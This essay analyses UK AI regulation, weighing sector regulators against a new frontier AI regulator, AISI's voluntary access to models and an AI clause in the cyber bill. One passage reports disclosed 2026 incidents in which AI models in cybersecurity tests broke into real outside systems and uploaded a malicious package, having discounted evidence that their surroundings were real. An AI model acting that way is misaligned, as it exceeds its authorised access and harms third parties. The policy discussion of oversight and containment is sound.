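Principles-based regulation would require the tool to be fair and leave insurers and regulators to work out what that means. Suppose the tool never uses ethnicity but charges more in certain postcodes where many residents belong to ethnic minorities, so that people from those minorities pay more on average. Under the Equality Act 2010 this could be indirect discrimination unless the insurer can justify it, for example by showing that claims there cost more. The Financial Conduct Authority would also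 ask whether customers get fair value, and the Information Commissioner's Office whether the insurer uses personal data fairly. A broad principle can cover pricing methods nobody has thought of yet, but the insurer may have to satisfy three regulators before it knows whether its prices are lawful.

The 2023 AI white paper relies on principles, expects regulators to enforce them according to risk, and rejects fixed categories for AI as a whole.

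Hampton's principles cover how regulators should behave, while the white paper's cover how AI should be built and used. The shared word "principles" causes some confusion, as does the overlap in vocabulary between the lists. Under the Legislative and Regulatory Reform Act 2006, regulators should be transparent and accountable. The white paper applies transparency to AI systems and accountability to the organisations behind them. A regulator could therefore follow the 2006 Act fully while the firms it oversees use opaque and unfair AI.

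### Early criticism and the government's reply

*Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (Roberts and colleagues, 2023) identified advantages in a flexible, sector-led approach but raised concerns about gaps between regulators, uneven powers and weak coordination. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, made similar criticisms in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), noting that large parts of the economy, including recruitment, have no dedicated regulator able to oversee AI properly. The institute wanted a legal duty on regulators to apply the principles, much more funding, and consideration of an ombudsman to help people harmed by AI.

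The government had already conceded much of this. The white paper notes in a footnote that legal regulators oversee only six kinds of legal work, so an AI service could write wills or contracts without their oversight. Ministers also acknowledged that many regulators lacked AI expertise, mainly because they were competing for a small pool of qualified people.

The government defended gaps in regulators' coverage by arguing that general law still applies there. A recruiter whose software rejects women unfairly is breaking the Equality Act even if no sector regulator oversees recruitment. But enforcement is weak, because the rejected applicant has to suspect the software, obtain evidence and probably bring her own claim, and the commission responsible for equality law can't fine the recruiter.

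The critics' case for coordination is stronger than any case for replacing the sector regulators. A single AI regulator would still need to understand insurance, medicine and employment, and Hampton rejected a single business inspectorate for much the same reason. But he was willing to create a new body for consumer protection because the job needed undivided attention. His principles therefore allow for a small central AI body with its own powers, which the white paper did not propose.

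Ministers had promised to respond to the consultation within six months but took more than ten. The UK government's response, also titled *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, came in February 2024. The government kept the principles voluntary, set up a central team to coordinate regulators and monitor risks, and asked leading regulators to publish their AI plans by the end of April. It also gave regulators £10 million to build skills and tools, compared with about £90 million for new AI research hubs.

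If an AI specialist costs £100,000 a year, £10 million pays for 20 of them for five years, shared between all the regulators. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded in May 2024 that the money was not enough. In March 2025 the government was still promising to identify regulators' future AI needs, according to *HMT: New Approach to Ensure Regulators and Regulation Support Growth*, a summary of that month's action plan by the trade association techUK.

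### What sector regulators have done

The Information Commissioner's Office had the most existing law to build on, since data protection law covers almost any AI system that uses personal data. In October 2023 it issued a preliminary enforcement notice to Snap, the owner of Snapchat, over the privacy risks of its My AI chatbot. Snap carried out a more thorough risk assessment, and the office closed the case in May 2024 without a fine. The regulator threatened a stronger measure and did not need to use it, which is how Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, which Hampton drew on, is supposed to work. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then loosened the limits on fully automated decisions, and the office promised a statutory code of practice on AI.

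The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates AI that diagnoses or treats patients as a medical device. British device law sorts products into risk classes, so the UK's approach in this field already resembles the EU AI Act. Makers can certify much of the lowest-class software themselves, but the agency plans to move many AI products into higher classes that need independent assessment. In 2024 it opened the AI Airlock, a sandbox for testing how to regulate such products. In 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

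Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires online platforms to protect users from illegal content. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into the social network X after people used Grok, the chatbot of X's sister company xAI, to make sexualised images of real people. Ofcom could investigate how X handled the images on its network, but it said in February that the way the Act treats chatbots prevented it from investigating the standalone Grok service for creating them. Ministers promised to change the law. Critics had warned of this kind of gap, which coordination between regulators could not have closed.

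The Financial Conduct Authority decided against special rules for AI. It relies on existing ones, such as the duty on firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and lets firms test AI products with its support. In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026), the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the authority, the Bank of England and the Treasury were taking a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. More than three-quarters of UK financial firms were already using AI.

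The committee asked the authority to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and which managers answer for the harm it causes. It also wanted stress tests of how firms would cope with an AI-driven market shock. The authority has good reason to avoid detailed rules, which could be out of date within months, but that is a poor argument against guidance, which a regulator can revise whenever it likes. The white paper's fictional insurer had delayed its pricing tool because it could not tell which rules applied, and joint guidance was supposed to solve that problem. Nearly three years after the white paper, MPs were still asking for guidance in one of the country's best-resourced areas of regulation.

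### The AI Growth Lab

In October 2025 the government proposed an AI Growth Lab, a set of sandboxes for testing AI products under temporarily relaxed rules. The government suggested starting in fields such as healthcare, transport, professional services and advanced manufacturing. Either central government or the regulators could run the sandboxes, and successful trials could lead to permanent changes in the law. Ministers said they would not relax consumer protection, safety, fundamental rights, workers' protections or intellectual property rights. The sandbox powers planned for the Regulating for Growth Bill would allow similar trials.

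The Growth Lab would suspend some of the rules themselves. This goes well beyond the white paper, which favoured starting with a sandbox that offers firms advice. It also goes beyond Hampton, who dealt only with administrative costs, because suspending rules could cut policy costs too.

Trying a change on a few firms before extending it to everyone is sensible, but firms that volunteer for a sandbox are likely to be more careful than average, and they know officials are watching. If 20 of them run a product for a year without harming anyone, that is weak evidence that the rule suspended for them is unnecessary for other firms.

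## Whether existing regulators can oversee general-purpose and frontier AI

Sector regulators find AI easiest to oversee when it has a specific job, such as reading scans or pricing insurance. But the same general-purpose model can draft a bank's letters, summarise a patient's notes and write code for a water company. The most capable of these models, known as frontier AI, can also find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Hampton's rule was that government should not create a new regulator where an existing one can do the work, so the case for a new one depends on whether any existing regulator can oversee these models.

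The argument that existing regulators are enough has four premises:

1. Harms from AI arise in uses that existing regulators already cover.
2. Regulators can control those harms at the point of use, through the firms that use the model.
3. Regulators can see enough to assess the risk.
4. Acting once there is evidence of harm is early enough.

If all four are true, a new regulator would duplicate work without making anyone safer, but the argument fails if any one is false. For example, a regulator with full legal authority over a harm can do little if it learns of the danger too late.

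### Harms inside and outside regulated uses

Most everyday harms from AI arise in uses that someone already regulates. For example, a model can affect who is refused a loan only when a lender uses it to make lending decisions, and the lender already answers to the Financial Conduct Authority and must obey the Equality Act. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls the existing law "patchy and confused", but Parliament could fill many of the gaps by giving current regulators more powers and money.

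The testing incidents of summer 2026 are much harder to fit into this picture. Between July and September Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

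No bank or hospital was using these models, so no sector regulator had a firm to question. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes hacking a crime only if the person doing it knows the access is unauthorised, and the testers thought the targets were simulated. In Britain the data protection regulator could act if personal data leaked, and other regulators could ask the victims about their defences. But no British regulator is responsible for checking how a developer contains a model while testing it.

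Even if Anthropic disclosed the incidents itself and has strong commercial reasons to prevent more, as a defender of the current system could argue, that is a reason to trust developers and doesn't show that a regulator covers them. In an October written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) told Parliament that the government "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks.

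### Control at the point of use

The case for controlling AI where people use it is that the danger depends on the use. A chatbot that invents facts is much more dangerous when it recommends doses of medicine than when it recommends films. A hospital knows how it is using the chatbot, and can check the answers or switch it off. A single standard for the model would probably be too strict for films or too lax for medicine.

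The Joint Committee on Human Rights objects that organisations using a model often can't fix it. The committee found that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to their customers, who often have fewer resources and are badly placed to spot risks. A GP surgery, for example, cannot retrain a model that gives bad advice. Large customers can bargain, and according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026), large organisations increasingly ask suppliers for evidence of security and model behaviour before using AI with sensitive information. The surgery lacks that bargaining power, so it would benefit from legal duties on the developer.

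Open-weight models are a more serious problem. When a developer publishes a model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. Users can remove the safeguards, and criminals who use the model do not answer to a sector regulator. The developer can't recall the copies, so the last chance to control all of them is just before release.

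However, a new British regulator might not be able to use that chance either. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) says Chinese developers are increasingly releasing open-weight models, and that most of the most advanced models come from American and Chinese firms outside the UK's jurisdiction. Control at the point of use is therefore not enough for open-weight models, but this is a stronger argument for international agreement and better cyber defences than for a UK regulator.

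### What regulators can see

The government relies heavily on the AI Security Institute (AISI) to find out what advanced models can do. The institute has more than 100 technical specialists and tests these models for dangerous capabilities. It recently found that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. Few sector regulators could run such a test, but they don't need to if the institute shares its results.

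AISI is part of government, not a regulator. It has no legal power to demand access to models, so it sees them before release only if developers agree. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. In May 2024, according to Wired-Gov, another Commons committee was already concerned by suggestions that some developers had not given the institute access to their models for pre-release testing.

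Voluntary access could also bias what AISI sees, because a developer that expects a bad result has the most reason to delay. Hampton advised regulators to carry out some random inspections, but AISI cannot use them to correct this bias because companies may refuse access.

Constantin, citing the Guardian, reports that officials fear AISI could lose its early access to American tools if the government creates a new regulator. Companies may well speak more freely to a tester that cannot punish them. Ministers could protect some of that openness by leaving AISI as the tester and giving enforcement to another body. But the government cannot count on access that companies might withdraw because Parliament passes a law they dislike.

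Even when regulators have good access, someone has to combine their evidence. A fault in a widely used model could go unnoticed for weeks, like the telephone scam in Hampton's review. Suppose an update causes 60 complaints in a month, spread evenly across six regulators that each open an inquiry after 20 complaints. Each regulator receives only ten, so none opens an inquiry. A body that received all the complaints would have 20 in about ten days. It would not have to be a regulator, as long as the regulators passed on their complaints promptly.

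### Waiting for evidence of harm

Waiting to legislate has advantages. Thresholds based on today's best models may be out of date within a year, and defining frontier AI too broadly will burden harmless products. When harms are small and reversible, such as a chatbot misquoting a shop's refund policy, regulators can learn from the first few cases. A government spokesperson told Business Quarter in September 2026 that any new measures would be based on evidence, but that nobody should assume the existing framework "will always be sufficient".

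Waiting for evidence works badly when the harm is irreversible, as with the release of a dangerous open-weight model, and a clean record is little evidence about the risk of rare disasters. Turning evidence into regulatory powers also takes time. The Environment Agency waited about five years for the civil sanctions that followed Hampton's review. If the evidence on frontier AI arrived today, a similar delay would last until the end of 2031.

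Supporters of waiting can point out that ministers moved much faster in 2026, when they proposed new powers over AI within six weeks of Anthropic's last disclosure. That is a fair reply, but it depends on a mild incident coming before a severe one. Parliament could reduce the risk by creating powers early and letting ministers decide later how to use them.

### Promises of a frontier law

In February 2024, the government accepted part of the case against relying on existing regulators. In its response to the white paper consultation, it said that highly capable general-purpose systems did not fit neatly within any one regulator's remit. It suggested binding duties for the small number of companies developing them, but only if voluntary measures and existing legal powers proved inadequate.

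Labour went further in its manifesto that summer, promising binding regulation of the "handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models. In the King's Speech in July, the new government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the legislation would come in 2025 and make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding, but no bill appeared.

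In June 2026 a peer told the House of Lords that "wait and see" had produced only "partial, piecemeal and voluntary action" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). By then some AI companies were also asking for rules, and OpenAI has backed binding UK requirements for frontier developers. A company may support rules that suit it and burden its rivals, but OpenAI's position weakens the claim that any binding duty would drive developers away.

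Ministers sounded more open to legislation in the autumn. Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. Later that month, Narayan said in a letter to Liam Byrne, the chair of the business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

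### The AI clause in the cyber bill

In October the government took a narrower approach by adding a clause on AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health. The bill also covers data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT, and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government tabled the amendment on 19 October to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. A consultation with industry would follow, along with secondary legislation, which ministers make under powers in an Act.

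*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical commentary, describes much broader powers, under which the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models and penalise those that refuse. The bill could cover a model's developer as a critical supplier if an energy company used the model. Smith objects that ministers introduced the clause at the last main stage for amendments, leaving Parliament little time to examine it. The complaint is reasonable, and the promised consultation only partly addresses it, because Parliament will already have granted the powers.

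The clause's reach will depend on the secondary legislation, but the bill's link to essential services limits it in any case. In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*, Narayan defended the bill's "tight" scope, arguing that a failure in these services could threaten lives. Ministers could use the clause to examine a model that runs in a power company, but it is poorly suited to a model that helps someone design a biological weapon.

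A backbench proposal had put more emphasis on emergencies. In June, Alex Sobel, who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, proposed an amendment for cases where AI used in a data centre causes or contributes to a security failure in important networks (Sobel, 2026, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*). In a report a month after the government tabled its own clause, the business committee still listed the lack of a power to stop a model among the gaps in UK law.

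The clause was not yet law at the end of November. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* page shows that the bill began in the Commons and had reached the Lords by June. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office promised to pass the bill and to table another amendment, this one on reviewing whether the bill should cover government services.

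### Access to American models

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a wider law on the BBC's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg* on 6 December. He argued that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty because Britain might lose access to frontier models. EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) quotes him calling such a requirement "counter-productive". Corbett's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (2026) reports his view that it is "not as easy" as passing a law and expecting the risks to vanish.

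The worry about access is serious because Britain has no developer of its own building general-purpose models at the frontier, and defenders need good models to find security flaws before attackers do. Smith gives the example of a flaw that researchers found in October, using OpenAI's tools, in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites.

Smith also cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11 per cent in the EU. The UK's rate is almost two-thirds of the EU's, although only the EU has a dedicated AI law. If that law explained the whole difference, it would affect about four releases in every hundred. A British law could have a larger effect, because developers have less to lose by leaving a market of about 70 million people than one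 of about 450 million, or a smaller effect if it required only tests that developers already run for AISI.

Byrne replies to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. In principle it can, but the risk of losing access depends on which terms it sets. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, has called for testing before release to become the norm, so the disagreement within the British state is partly about whether the law should require it.

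The access argument also differs from Hampton's, because it would apply equally if Parliament gave an existing regulator the power to require tests.

Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants international agreement first. He plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that benefits the public. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he is aiming for agreement at the November 2027 summit but accepts that governments may have to start on safeguards sooner. There is no timetable for a British AI bill.

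A common standard would ease Reynolds's worry, since developers would gain little by avoiding Britain if other large markets had the same rules. But an international agreement does not by itself place legal duties on companies in the UK. If ministers want the independent checks to be binding, Parliament will still have to legislate and someone will have to enforce the law.

### What the two committees propose

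The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants an AI bill and a new regulator. The bill would ban the most dangerous uses, require prior approval for some high-risk activities, and place duties on whoever is best able to prevent harm, including developers. The committee's examples of harm include managers disciplining workers without reasonable cause after software flagged them, and people scanning faces in public without consent. The government's reply of 20 November emphasised the role of existing regulators.

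That reply is stronger for these examples than for frontier AI. Data protection and equality law already apply to employers and to those who scan faces, even if enforcement is weak. The committee has a stronger case for duties on developers, because existing regulators mostly deal with organisations that use AI.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concentrated on frontier safety and found ten gaps, most of which bear directly on the argument for relying on existing regulators:

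| Premise | Gaps that count against it |
|---|---|
| Harms arise in uses that regulators cover | Weak controls on training, containment and developers' internal use of models |
| Regulators can control harms at the point of use | No power to restrict or halt deployment; inadequate liability and redress |
| Regulators can see enough | No legal right of access to models; no independent checks on safety claims; no compulsory incident reports; weak protection for whistleblowers |
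| Acting after evidence of harm is early enough | No agreed limits on acceptable risk; no required safety evidence before release; weak safeguards for irreversible release |

The committee doubts that any one measure would be enough. It suggests combining targeted rules, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. This would be more flexible than a single AI law, but several new duties could recreate the overlap that Hampton criticised unless one body takes the lead.

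### Would a frontier regulator break Hampton's rule?

Hampton's rule applies to the creation of new regulators, so Parliament could give an existing one new powers over frontier AI without breaking it. The obvious candidates are the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and Ofcom. But the ICO deals with AI mainly where it involves personal data, and Ofcom mainly where it involves communications and online platforms. Either would have to build most of the necessary expertise while competing with AISI for the same specialists.

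AISI already has the expertise, and giving it legal powers would avoid creating another organisation. But companies might be warier of it once it could penalise them. A small, separate regulator that relied on AISI's tests would keep testing apart from enforcement. Hampton disliked very small regulators, but this one would oversee very few firms. With 50 staff and ten developers to oversee, it would have five people per developer.

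Such a regulator could start with few detailed rules. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung, Carlier and colleagues, 2024) proposed that governments first require frontier developers to follow broad safety principles, supervise them closely and urgently build up expertise, then add more specific rules as regulators learn what works. Unlike the principles in the 2023 white paper, these would be legally binding. Broad principles leave firms less certain and cost more to enforce, which is easier to justify for ten large companies than for thousands of small ones.

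In a speech in October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan compared the present to 1833, when Parliament created a new regulator, the factory inspectorate, because earlier laws had achieved little with no one able to enforce them. The inspectorate's four inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills, while AISI has far more experts but no comparable right.

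A frontier regulator would meet Hampton's condition if it did only work that no existing body can do: checking containment, getting access to models before release, collecting incident reports and stopping a dangerous model. A regulator for every use of AI would be much harder to justify, because it would repeat work that sector regulators already do. The narrower body would be worth creating only if American developers complied with it. The October clause, if it becomes law, will be an early test of whether they do.
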